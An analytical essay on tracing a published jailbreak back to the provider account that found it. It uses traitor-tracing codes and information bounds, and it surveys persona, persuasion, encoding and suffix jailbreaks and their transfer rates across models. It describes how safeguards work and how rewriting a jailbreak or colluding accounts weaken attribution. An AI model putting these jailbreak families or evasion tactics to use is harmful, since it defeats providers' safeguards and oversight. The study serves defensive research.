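# Why the text of a jailbreak says little about the account it came from, and how rewriting removes what it does say

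## What tracing a published jailbreak to an account would require

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that makes an AI model produce output its safeguards are meant to block. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The companies that run them (providers) train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with malicious software, and some users work to get around the refusals. Many of those users publish what works. *Blind Compliance* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks that give the model a persona, describes jailbreaks as freely available and widely distributed in the communities that collect them. The creator of the jailbreak it analyses publicly takes credit for it.

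Suppose a provider with one million accounts finds a working jailbreak on a public forum, posted under a name that matches no customer. The provider wants to know which account found the jailbreak, and it starts with only the text. Picking one account out of a million from the text takes about 20 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the list of candidates. The provider's logs of what each account sent are separate evidence, and rewriting the published text does not change them.

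### What a jailbreak has to get past

Commercial models usually have several defences. A post by the AI developer Anthropic about the cybersecurity safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. In safety training, also called refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples of requests to decline until it also declines new ones that resemble them. Classifiers are separate AI systems that run alongside the model. An input classifier checks the prompt, an output classifier checks the answer, and either can stop an exchange even when the model would have answered. Access controls determine who may use the model and for what. Offline monitoring reviews the traffic afterwards, so it can't block a request as it is made.

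A provider can adjust these barriers. Anthropic sets its classifiers with a "safety margin", which blocks some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A provider that can change the boundary between models can in principle also change it between accounts. Each such version of the refusal training, the filters or the instructions is a *safeguard variant*. A jailbreak can be traced through the safeguards only if more than one variant exists.

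It helps to separate the harm an attacker wants from the trick used to get it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, call the first a hazard and the second an attack, and note that one attack can be used for every hazard. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction between goal and framing. In its harmless example, the goal is to get advice on how to stop people from pirating one's work. The framing presents this as a job for a film consultant, who has to describe in detail how a clever character protects his books and music.

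Jailbreaks fall into families according to the trick:

- Role-play or persona jailbreaks have the model speak as a character, or write inside a story, where the blocked answer would be in keeping.
- Persuasion jailbreaks use the means that work on reluctant people, such as claims of authority, pleading and pressure.
- Encoding jailbreaks disguise the request, for instance with the vowels removed or in ROT13 (a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet), two of the types that *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) lists.
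- Optimised suffixes come from an automated search, in which a program keeps altering a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) at the end of a request until a particular model complies; the result is often unreadable.

Types of jailbreak overlap. *Blind Compliance* connects persona jailbreaks with research on coercive control, the pattern of domination found in abusive relationships, which suggests that at least some persona jailbreaks are close to persuasion.

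Most jailbreak techniques are public. Maple and colleagues took all the attacks in their benchmark from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. They report results for eleven of them on eight open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Disguising the requests raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, and role-play and ready-made templates were among the most effective techniques. Three of the five larger models, however, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a familiar jailbreak. Still, a user who copies a technique and has no special knowledge of the target can have some success on many models, and the jailbreak posted on the forum may well have started with a borrowed technique.

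Knowing which models a jailbreak works on can help a provider trace it, but knowing how many kinds of harmful request it unblocks can't. A *universal* jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful requests on a model. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks scores this as breadth, the number of distinct offensive tasks on which the same technique works. Breadth is what makes a jailbreak dangerous. A jailbreak *transfers* if someone finds it on one model or variant and it also works on another, as many do, including some optimised suffixes. If a text unblocks everything on a single variant and fails on all the rest, the provider can look among the accounts that had that variant. The provider learns nothing about the finder from a text that unblocks one minor request on every variant.

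### Traitor tracing

Cryptographers have worked on a similar-looking problem for some thirty years. In *Tracing Traitors*, Chor, Fiat and Naor (1994) devised schemes for finding the source of a leak when many parties have access to the same sensitive data. In a leading case, pay television, the broadcaster encrypts its programmes and every paying household has a decoder containing keys. A subscriber who gives those keys to someone building pirate decoders is the traitor. Traitor tracing gives each recipient a slightly different copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient.

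*Threshold Traitor Tracing*, by Naor and Pinkas, describes how such a scheme works. The broadcaster makes a pool of random keys and gives each subscriber a different selection from it. It encrypts each block of the programme under a fresh key and sends the block with shares of that key, locked with keys from the pool. Every legitimate decoder can unlock enough shares to rebuild the fresh key. Giving each household its own key would instead require a separate encrypted message for every subscriber with each block, which is far too much for a large audience. A pirate decoder can also rebuild the fresh key, but only with keys that came from legitimate decoders. Its selection of keys reveals at least one source, provided that no more than some fixed number of subscribers pooled their keys. Investigators can find that source without opening the decoder, by feeding it signals and watching what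 it decrypts.

This arrangement is strong because the identifying keys are also the ones that decode, so a pirate who strips them out is left with a box that decodes nothing. Leaving out only some of them does not help much either. Naor and Pinkas remark that a decoder that works 90% of the time would fail in about one minute out of ten, and few customers would pay for it.

Films and documents are harder to protect, because they work just as well without the mark. Boneh and Shaw (1998) studied that case in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*. Each buyer's copy carries a row of small hidden marks, and several buyers can find some of them by comparing their copies. Suppose each mark is a 0 or a 1, and one buyer's copy has 0110 while another's has 0011. The two buyers discover the marks in the second and fourth places, where their copies differ, and can set those as they like.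 They don't notice the marks in the first and third places, where their copies agree, so the leaked copy still has a 0 and a 1 there. This example relies on the *marking assumption*, which is that leakers can find marks only where their copies differ and cannot alter marks they haven't found. Under that assumption, Boneh and Shaw could assign the marks so that a copy made from a limited number of others can still be traced to one of the people who made it.

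The marking assumption is weaker for AI models than for films. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) deals with leaked copies of a model that several organisations have trained together. Each organisation's copy gives its own prearranged answers to a set of trigger inputs, and these answers serve as its marks. Two dishonest members can average the parameters of their copies, and the merged model stays accurate on the real task but loses most of the prearranged answers. Some triggers then produce an answer that belonged to neither member, which the marking assumption rules out, even though the leaked model itself is what was marked.

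### A jailbreak is a new text

A published jailbreak is a text that the finder wrote while using the model, not a copy of anything the provider marked. The model, its filters and its instructions stay on the provider's servers. By contrast, a pirate decoder contains the traitor's keys and a leaked film contains the buyer's marks because someone copied them.

The marking assumption doesn't apply here, because it limits what a leaker can do to marks already in a copy, and the writer of a jailbreak produces new text. The provider's variant can leave a trace only indirectly, through the influence its refusals had on what the finder tried next and finally kept. Naor and Pinkas exclude a rather similar leak from their own scheme, that of a subscriber who decrypts a programme and rebroadcasts the picture. Their reason, that running a pirate station is expensive and risky, doesn't apply to posting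 a few paragraphs on a forum.

In one counter-example, though, newly made exploits could often be traced to the system used to make them. In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) worked with image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by slightly changing a picture's pixels. They trained copies of one classifier under different secret keys, each a rule about which internal values the network should never produce on ordinary pictures. Their main purpose was to stop a doctored picture made on one copy from working on another, but they noticed that they could often tell which copy a doctored picture came from. They tested this with four keys, training a standard statistical classifier on 5,000 doctored pictures and trying it on 10,000 others.

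For pictures made with one simple attack, the test identified the right copy 72% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. When it attributed a picture to one of the two keys that differed most from the others, it was right 90% of the time. When it attributed a picture to one of the two keys that resembled each other, it was right a little over 50% of the time. Mixing in two more attack methods lowered the overall rate to 40%, and the test then identified fewer than three in ten of the pictures from the two distinctive keys.

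This shows that a fresh exploit can be traced under favourable conditions. The simple attack uses the parameters of one copy to calculate which way to change each pixel, so the picture ends up containing a lot of information about that copy, whether or not the attacker wants it there. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) builds on the same effect when it proposes that a seller could plant a different feature in each customer's copy and trace attacks by their imprint. It offers this only as an idea for later work, and notes that an attacker would then probably need a more sophisticated method to stay hidden. Among jailbreaks, the closest equivalent is an optimised suffix. Someone who types role-play prompts into a chat window gets only a series of refusals and answers, which contain far less information about the variant that produced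 them.

Tracing is also harder with many accounts. Four keys are few, and Shumailov and colleagues do not think a separate key for every cheap mass-market device is practical. They suggest one for each of several dozen families of devices. If one million accounts were divided evenly among fifty variants, 20,000 accounts would share each variant.

### Three conditions

For the provider to get from the forum post to an account by way of the text, all of the following have to be true:

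1. The jailbreak depends on the account, either because it exploits something about the safeguard variant which that account received or because it reflects the habits of the person who wrote it.
2. That dependence shows in the text.
3. What shows in the text survives until publication.

Dependence is likely to be weakest for the most ordinary jailbreaks. Anthropic's severity scale scores discoverability, giving the top score to a technique that is public or very easy to find and zero to one that takes months of specialist work. Any of the million account holders could have come up with an easily found jailbreak, probably on any variant.

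A jailbreak can also depend on the variant it was written against without revealing which variant that was. Suppose the finder's variant refused ten drafts and accepted the eleventh, and only the eleventh was posted to the forum. The refusals may have shaped every revision, but if the other variants would also have accepted the eleventh draft, its text doesn't distinguish the finder's variant from the others. The provider can check by running the posted text on each variant and ruling out those that refuse it. It needs the variants as they were when the finder was working (Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change over time), and it has to try each one several times, because a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

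Before a jailbreak is published, its finder may shorten it, translate it or insert it into someone else's template. Communities that collect jailbreaks also share them, so the person who posts one may have neither found nor written it.

The first condition covers two possible sources of *account-specific signal*, meaning anything in a published jailbreak that makes one account more likely than another to be its source: the variant and the writer. The provider looks for the variant's trace by running the text and observing what it does, which leads at best to the group of accounts that shared the variant. The writer's trace is in the wording, syntax and punctuation, and the provider looks for it by comparing the post with other writing by the same person (stylometry). This leads to a person, who may have several accounts or share one with others. Not every jailbreak contains both traces. An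 optimised suffix has no human author whose habits could show, while a two-page persona prompt contains a lot of someone's prose but may contain nothing about the variant it was tried on.

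## How much a working jailbreak can reveal about its source

A provider can run a published jailbreak on each of its safeguard variants to learn about the jailbreak's source. How much it learns depends mostly on how many variants the jailbreak works on, and a short calculation gives the upper limit.

### Counting in bits

If the provider with one million accounts considers each one equally likely to be the source before it reads the text, it needs log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.93 bits of information to identify the right one.

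Each bit of evidence halves the list of suspects, so bits from independent pieces of evidence add up. The provider needs less from the text if it already has other evidence. If its logs have cut the list to 1,000 accounts, another 9.97 bits are enough to identify the right one.

### The evidence in one leak

When the provider tests the published jailbreak, it works on the finder's own variant with probability *p* and on another variant chosen at random with probability *t*, the transfer rate. The finder presumably saw the jailbreak work, but *p* can still be below 1 because a model's answers vary and the provider may have changed the variant.

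If the jailbreak works on an account's variant, that result is p/t times as likely for the finder's account as for an innocent one. With p = 1 and t = 0.5, the ratio is 2, which is one bit of evidence against the account. If the jailbreak fails, the ratio is (1 − p)/(1 − t). When p = 1 this is zero, and the provider can rule the account out. The evidence in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. A positive value counts against the account and a negative value counts in its favour.

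On the finder's own account the first result comes up with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The average evidence against the finder from one leak is therefore

D(p‖t) = p log₂(p/t) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − t)).

Statisticians call this the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between two biased coins. It is zero when p = t, as it should be for a jailbreak that works equally well on everyone's variant. When p = 1, the second term drops out and the formula becomes log₂(1/t).

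D(p‖t) is also a ceiling on what the test results can reveal about the variant, whatever method the provider uses to analyse them. Write S for the finder's variant and Y for the full list of results, one per variant. The mutual information between S and Y is the number of bits that Y gives about S on average. Calculating it exactly requires the overall distribution of Y, averaged over every variant the finder might have had. The upper bound in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), which goes back to Barber and Agakov (2003), avoids that calculation. It swaps the overall distribution for any convenient reference distribution, and the answer can then only come out too high, because the error is itself a relative entropy and relative entropies are never negative. (There is a line-by-line derivation in *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017).)

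We can bound the mutual information by comparing the real distribution of results with a reference distribution in which the jailbreak works on each variant independently with probability t. If the finder was on variant s, the real distribution differs from the reference only in that the jailbreak works on s with probability p instead of t. The relative entropy between the two distributions is then D(p‖t) whichever variant s is, and the mutual information can't exceed it.

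The number of variants sets a second ceiling. With two variants, a leak can give at most one bit, even if jailbreaks never transfer. With fifty, it can give at most log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits. Close to this ceiling, D(p‖t) somewhat overestimates the information. For fifty variants, p = 1 and t = 0.0275, the formula gives 5.18 bits but the exact figure is 4.59, because the finder's own variant is a noticeable share of the few variants the jailbreak works on.

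D(p‖t) accounts only for whether the text works. A provider could also study the text for traces of the variant, as Shumailov and colleagues did with the pixels of their doctored pictures. Fano's inequality converts their error rates into a minimum amount of information. They identified the right key out of four 72% of the time, so each picture carried at least 0.70 of the 2 bits available. With mixed attacks they succeeded 40% of the time, which guarantees only 0.08 bits. Such traces could add to the evidence from an optimised suffix, but the total could not exceed the second ceiling.

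### Worked cases

Singling out one account in a million takes about 19.93 bits, so the smallest number of leaks that could do it is 19.93 divided by the bits per leak, rounded up.

| p (works on the finder's variant) | t (works on another variant) | Most bits per leak | Fewest leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0275 | 5.18 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.152 | 132 |
| 0.75 | 0.609 | 0.064 | 312 |
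| 0.717 | 0.695 | 0.0017 | about 12,000 |

A jailbreak in the top row works on fewer than 3% of the other variants. Three such leaks give 15.6 bits, so the provider needs a fourth. The rate can be even lower. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes optimised on base models stopped working altogether on versions of the same models with a small set of extra trained parameters. At t = 0 the formula gives infinitely many bits, so only the number of variants limits the evidence. With fifty variants, the provider would still need at least four leaks.

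At t = 0.5, each leak clears about half of the innocent accounts still on the list. At t = 0.9, each leak clears only about one in ten, and the provider would need 132 jailbreaks from the same person to identify the account.

The rates in the fourth row come from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). Prompts that reliably broke one of their models also reliably broke a second model built on the same pretraining run 75.0% of the time, but a model from another run on the same data only 60.9% of the time. Treating the two runs as two safeguard variants is a stretch, but it illustrates a weak dependence. The 14-point difference gives less than a fifteenth of a bit of evidence. When p and t are close, D(p‖t) is roughly (p − t)²/(2t(1 − t) ln 2), so halving the difference cuts the evidence to about a quarter.

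The rates are even closer in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), where a search produced jailbreaks against one defence at a time. The jailbreaks got through the defence they were aimed at 71.7% of the time and the other defences 69.5% of the time, excluding a guard model that blocked nearly everything. At those rates, tracing would take 12,000 published jailbreaks, and nobody will publish that many.

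Starting from a shorter list helps in proportion. With 1,000 suspects the first three rows fall to two leaks, ten and 66.

### What the counts take for granted

A provider can add up bits from several leaks only if it reassigns accounts to variants between them. Suppose it has fifty variants and never reassigns an account. The first leak might narrow the search to the 20,000 accounts that share the finder's variant. Every later leak from the same finder gives the same 20,000, so the total never passes 5.64 bits. Reassigning accounts after each leak spreads those 20,000 across different variants before the finder writes the next jailbreak. The provider also has to know which assignment was in force when the finder wrote each one. If the finder waits three months before posting, the provider may compare the text with the wrong assignment and rule out the finder's account.

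The leaks also have to come from one source. A forum name is some evidence of that, but people repost each other's jailbreaks. Suppose p = 1 and the provider crosses off every account that doesn't fit all of the leaks. If one of the leaks is someone else's work, the finder's account fits it only with probability t, so the provider crosses off the finder's account half the time at t = 0.5 and 97% of the time at t = 0.0275. The more evidence a leak carries, the more damage it does when the provider attributes it to the wrong person.

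Leaks are also not independent if the finder writes one jailbreak and posts five versions of it without retesting them. The versions work on much the same variants, so together they count as about one leak. Other people can also remove evidence by rewriting a jailbreak before it reaches the forum.

A single average for t also hides differences between jailbreaks. Suppose half of all jailbreaks work on 90% of other variants and half work on 10%. The average is 0.5, and two leaks at that rate would leave 250,000 innocent accounts on the list. One leak of each kind would leave only 90,000. The provider gets a better estimate by running each text on every variant and using that text's own rate.

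Finally, the formula assumes that a jailbreak's results on the other variants are independent of its result on the finder's variant. If some variants are closely related, a jailbreak found on one will tend to work on its relatives too. The pattern of results may then identify the family with more certainty than D(p‖t) implies, and the variant within that family with less.

### Innocent accounts that also fit

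For a provider about to suspend somebody, the number of innocent accounts that fit the evidence matters more than the number of bits. If p = 1 and there are many variants, each innocent account fits one leak with probability t and all k leaks with probability t^k. The expected number of innocent accounts that fit all k leaks is about 1,000,000 × t^k.

| t | After 1 leak | After 2 | After 4 | After 20 | Leaks until fewer than 0.01 remain |
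|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0275 | 27,500 | 756 | 0.57 | practically 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 62,500 | 0.95 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 810,000 | 656,100 | 121,577 | 175 |

Even in the best case, a single leak can't justify an accusation, because the finder is one of about 27,500 accounts that fit. It is also unsafe to stop once the evidence reaches 19.93 bits. After four leaks at t = 0.0275, there is a 44% chance that at least one innocent account fits all four. That does little harm if the finder is a customer, because the provider then has two or three names and knows it has to look further. But the finder may have worked on another company's model, or used a stolen account that the provider has since deleted. If so, a single name left on the list belongs to an innocent customer. Waiting until the expected number of innocent accounts that fit drops below 0.01 takes two more leaks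 at t = 0.0275, seven more at t = 0.5 and 43 more at t = 0.9.

With few variants the list shrinks more slowly, because an innocent account may happen to be on the same variant as the finder. With fifty variants the chance of that is one in fifty, so an innocent account fits a leak with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0275, or 0.047. After four leaks about five innocent accounts would remain instead of 0.57, and the provider would need a fifth leak to bring the expected number below one.

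The result is also sensitive to mistakes about t. Suppose the provider believes t is 0.5 but it is really 0.6. After twenty leaks, the provider expects about one innocent account on its list when there are actually about 37.

When p is below 1, one failed test no longer rules out an account, so the provider has to keep a running score for each account. With p = 0.75 and t = 0.609, an account gains 0.30 bits each time the jailbreak works on its variant and loses 0.65 bits each time it fails. The finder's score rises by 0.064 bits per leak on average, and an innocent account's falls by 0.069. The provider accuses an account when its score passes a threshold. The probability that an innocent account ever passes a threshold of Z bits is at most 2^−Z, however many leaks the provider scores. With a million accounts, a threshold of 26.6 bits therefore keeps the expected number of wrongly accused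 accounts below 0.01.

The finder's average score reaches 26.6 bits after about 415 leaks, compared with 312 in the earlier count. The score also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of over 8 bits after 415 leaks, and about half of all finders would still be under the threshold at that point.

A running score of this kind is standard in tracing. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024), in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, use one to find who leaked a copy of a jointly trained model. They give the leaked model trigger inputs one at a time, adjust every participant's score after each answer, and stop when someone's score passes a threshold that keeps the false positive rate below one in a million. They have 1,000 triggers and can use as many as they like, whereas a provider tracing a jailbreak has to wait for the next post.

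### Several accounts working together

Someone with two accounts on different variants can try each jailbreak on both and publish only those that work on both. Because some jailbreaks transfer more widely than others, the ones that pass this test are more likely to work on the innocent accounts' variants too. If every jailbreak had the same transfer rate, working on a second variant would not make a jailbreak more likely to work on a third, and the test would make little difference to the innocent accounts.

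In the mixture where half of all jailbreaks work on 90% of other variants and half work on 10%, nine in ten of those that also work on a second account are the kind that transfers widely. If only jailbreaks that pass this test are published, their average transfer rate is 0.82 instead of 0.5, and testing on a third account raises it to 0.89. One leak then leaves 820,000 or 890,000 innocent accounts on the list, instead of 500,000.

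Collusion dominates the literature on marked copies, and its effect on tracing is well understood. Suppose each mark in a film is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and c buyers make a pirate copy by taking each mark from one of their copies at random. On average, an innocent buyer's marks match the pirate copy in half the places, while a lone leaker's match everywhere. Each colluder's marks match in a fraction 1/2 + 1/(2c) of the places on average, because 1/c of the marks came from that colluder's own copy and half of the rest match by chance. That is 75% for two colluders, 60% for five and 55% for ten.

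Putting those figures into D(p‖t), with t = 0.5, gives 0.189, 0.029 and 0.0072 bits per mark for groups of two, five and ten. Singling out one buyer in a million takes 20 marks for a lone leaker, 106 for a pair, 687 for a group of five and about 2,760 for a group of ten. Doubling the group from five to ten quadruples the number of marks because, as before, a member's lead over an innocent buyer shrinks in proportion to 1/c, and the evidence shrinks with the square of the lead. For large groups the number of marks approaches 2c² ln n, where n is the number of buyers. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) gives the same length as the best for advanced decoders in its survey of earlier work.

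Real colluders can do better than choosing their marks at random. The codes that Gábor Tardos devised handle any strategy the group might use, as long as the marking assumption holds. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) describes how they work. For each place in the code, the distributor secretly picks a bias, usually close to 0 or 1. If the bias is 10%, each user has a 10% chance of getting a 1 there and otherwise gets a 0. When the leaked copy has a 1 in that place, users with a 1 gain 3 points and users with a 0 lose a third of a point. When it has a 0, users with a 0 gain a third of a point and users with a 1 lose 3. Sharing a rare mark with the leaked copy therefore counts for much more than sharing a common one. Innocent users' scores average out to zero, while the colluders' combined score climbs, and the distributor accuses anyone whose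 total passes a threshold.

The lopsided biases also limit what the colluders can do. At a position where nearly everyone has a 0, a small group usually has only 0s, and under the marking assumption the group can't change them. The distributor keeps the biases secret because colluders who knew them could pick the marks that incriminate them least.

Laarhoven and de Weger require such a scheme to be sound, meaning it rarely accuses an innocent user, and complete, meaning it rarely fails to accuse at least one guilty user. For both, the code's length has to grow with c² ln(n/ε), where ε is the accepted probability of accusing any innocent user. Tardos's original proof multiplied this expression by a constant of 100. Laarhoven and de Weger reduced the constant to 23.79 for groups of any size, and to about 4.93 in the limit of large groups. For large groups, no code with marks of 0 and 1 can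 get below about 1.39.

With a million users and ε = 0.01, a code with a constant of 23.79 needs about 1,750 marks against two colluders and 43,800 against ten. The lower limit for ten is about 2,550, though this applies a large-group result to a small group. Even the longer codes are a great improvement on Boneh and Shaw's construction, whose length grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders.

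A distributor can use a shorter code if he can accept missing a pirate now and then, since he may catch him with the next film. According to Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, tolerating many missed detections more than halves the code length Tardos required, and typical error rates need only about a fifth of Tardos's length if the scores follow a bell curve. Distributors can also react to leaks as they happen, which cryptographers call dynamic tracing. *Dynamic Traitor Tracing for Arbitrary Alphabets* (2012) uses for comparison a dynamic version of the Tardos scheme. For large groups, its code is no shorter than that of the best static version, but with high probability it catches every colluder, while the static version is guaranteed to catch only one.

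### Which conditions a jailbreak violates

The natural way to apply these codes to jailbreaks is to treat each leak as one place in the code and the variant its finder had at the time as the mark. Jailbreaks violate the marking assumption in two ways. The more common is transfer, when a jailbreak also works on variants its finder didn't have. A leaked film has one mark in each place, which some colluder received. A jailbreak that works on thirty variants out of fifty is like a film with thirty different marks in the same place, most of them belonging to people who had nothing to do with the leak.

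The other violation occurs when the published text no longer works on any variant that the leakers had. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that their merged models broke the assumption in a similar way. They define the violation rate as the share of triggers that produce answers that break the assumption. A higher rate makes missed detections more likely. For a jailbreak from a single account, the corresponding rate is 1 − p.

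Getting enough marks is a bigger obstacle in practice. A film distributor decides how many marks to put in a copy, so one leaked film can carry all 43,800 of them, but a jailbreak supplies only one. Testing the same text more often only gives the provider a better estimate of which variants it gets past. Each further mark has to come from another jailbreak, which the leaker may never write. Even if they do, it may well be a variation on the last one, and the codes require each mark to be drawn independently.

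Tardos codes also assume a limit on the number of colluders. In Laarhoven and de Weger's model, each copy is a separate user, so someone with five copies counts as five colluders. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González warn that one participant in joint training could pose as several, and their scheme allows for at most six colluders. Opening another account with an AI provider is often easier than joining a training consortium, and the provider usually can't tell how many accounts a leaker has.

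A provider could meet the secrecy condition fairly easily, though, since customers have no reason to know which variant they are on or how many other accounts share it. If all the colluding accounts belong to one person, catching one of them may be enough.

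## Why role-play, persuasion and encoding jailbreaks work on many models

The evidence in a leak shrinks quickly as the transfer rate *t* rises. Handwritten jailbreaks often have a high *t* because they exploit weaknesses that most chat models share. Role-play and persuasion jailbreaks transfer between models far more often than encodings do, though some role-play prompts work well on only a few models.

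### What each family exploits

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) begins with two explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed for why jailbreaks work. The first, "competing objectives", is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, so a prompt can set one aim against the other. The second, "mismatched generalisation", is that the model can handle kinds of input that its refusal training did not cover.

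Role-play works mainly through competing objectives. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text that includes novels, film scripts and forum games. Poisoners in stories talk about poison, so a prompt that sets up such a character makes a harmful answer a likely continuation. The developer then trains the model to do what users ask, which includes staying in character, because people want help with fiction. Most developers want a model that can write a convincing villain, and they train on much the same novels and websites.

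Persuasion works because the right answer often depends on who is asking. A nurse who asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous should get an answer, but the model has only the text and can't check whether the person is a nurse. A false claim about a job or a research project can therefore work as well as a true one. A developer could close this gap by refusing to answer real nurses too, but few want to. Angell (2026), a researcher at New York University, said in a talk that "persona-based" attacks are probably the most common and most successful. He includes appeals to authority and claims of an educational purpose in that group, so it covers much of what counts as persuasion here.

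Encoding jailbreaks rely on mismatched generalisation. Models learn ROT13 and similar ciphers from examples on web pages, but the requests used in refusal training are mostly in plain language. A model may therefore decode and answer a request that it would refuse in plain English.

Being text also helps these jailbreaks work on many models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) asked why text jailbreaks transfer between language models when two earlier studies could not get doctored images to transfer between models that read pictures. They argue that attacks on the input itself can transfer, while attacks on a model's internal representation transfer only to models that arrange their representations in a similar way. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* applies this to pictures. Text enters every model as tokens from a fixed vocabulary,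 but each picture-reading model converts images into internal values with a component of its own. Those values mean something different in another model, while an English sentence can be given to any model unchanged.

### The same wording on several companies' models

Ball and colleagues tried 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests. The table gives the success rates of five types on four models with fairly weak safeguards: two versions of Vicuna, Alibaba's Qwen and MosaicML's MPT.

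| Type of jailbreak | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: amoral chatbot | 96.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% | 67.6% |
| Persona: evil confidant | 84.4% | 88.4% | 96.0% | 65.3% |
| Rules that forbid refusing | 83.5% | 72.7% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
| Harmless tasks around the request | 79.3% | 79.3% | 64.2% | 78.1% |
| Answer in a set data format | 26.1% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 69.3% |

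Both personas worked on most requests on all four models. The data format's success varied much more, and was nearly three times as high on one Vicuna as on the other. AI judges produced these figures, and when the researchers read some of the answers, they found that the judges had overrated a few other combinations. On three Llama models, which Meta had trained more thoroughly to refuse, most of the jailbreaks that Ball and colleagues selected as effective succeeded less than 20% of the time.

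Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found even larger differences between models. They applied 35 techniques to 300 harmful requests on five models. The amoral-chatbot persona succeeded more than 90% of the time on a model from Mistral AI, but no technique got above 14% on Llama 3.2 3B. Gemma 7B was most vulnerable to a request for an encyclopaedia article, Llama 3.1 8B to a persona with special developer privileges, and both Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B to a prompt that dictated the answer's opening words.

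Persona prompts also transfer between commercial models. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) describes a search for effective persona prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The resulting prompt cut refusals by 70% on GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, and by 50% on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Adding the personas to a persuasion technique raised its success by 10 to 30% across models. The refusal figures probably overstate how well working jailbreaks transfer, since a model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer.

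### Twenty models and 10,329 prompts

Angell, Brinkmann and He tested a wider range of models in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They applied 33 techniques to each of 313 harmful requests from a public test set, which gave 10,329 prompts. They ran every prompt ten times on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Another model then scored the roughly two million answers for harmfulness. The researchers chose a strict judge because weaker ones often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, which exaggerates how well jailbreaks transfer between models.

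They also measured how similar the models were without using jailbreaks. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations (the internal values it computes as it processes a text) at the last token of each prompt, in a layer around the middle or later. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. The more these lists overlap between two models, the more similar the models are. A score of 0.28 means about 28 of a prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, when chance would give about one. Because the measure depends only on which prompts are near each other, it can compare models of different sizes.

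Similar models tended to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. The relationship was weak across all 20 models and stronger among those with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell noted in his talk that no pair of highly similar models had a low transfer rate. Models from the same family were more alike, probably because developers train them on the same data or train one on another's output.

Stronger jailbreaks, meaning those that worked more reliably on the first model, were also more likely to transfer to another. People tend to post jailbreaks that work reliably, so the ones on forums probably transfer more often than the ones their finders discarded. A provider that estimates *t* from its own red team's drafts, including the weak ones, may therefore set *t* too low and overestimate the evidence in each leak.

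The ten runs of a prompt often scored differently, and for nearly one prompt in five they included both the lowest and the highest possible score. If a jailbreak works three times in ten on one of a provider's variants, a single run misses it 70% of the time, and ten runs all miss it about 3% of the time. Angell now thinks ten runs are far too few to catch rare failures. In later work with 10,000 runs per request, he found harmful requests with no jailbreak that got a harmful answer only once in several thousand attempts.

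Persona jailbreaks transferred between models far more often than ciphers did. The researchers present this as a qualitative pattern and suggest that natural-language attacks exploit representations the models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models.

An individual persona prompt can still work on only a few models. Angell said that the amoral-chatbot persona worked extremely well on only three to six of the 20 models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, where its average score was almost 0.9. If a provider had 20 safeguard variants that differed as much as these 20 models, the persona would work on two to five of the 19 variants that the finder didn't have. With p = 1, that would give between 1.9 and 3.2 bits of evidence about the variant. But this persona is public, so the account that posted it may not have tested it on any variant.

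### Why an encoding needs a target that can decode it

An encoding works only on a model that can decode the request but doesn't then refuse it. In an example from Angell, someone removes the vowels from a request for help with malicious software that controls another person's computer. The model doesn't refuse, but it misreads the request and explains a standard tool for logging in to a remote machine, which is no use to the attacker. A more capable model might read the request correctly, and then refuse it if its safety training covered that kind of disguise.

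Each encoding therefore works on a limited range of models, and that range changes over time. In *When “Competency” in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) think that developers probably now include common ciphers in safety training, but found that better reasoning also lets models decode ciphers that a user has just made up. Persona prompts require less capability, since almost any model that can hold a conversation can play a character.

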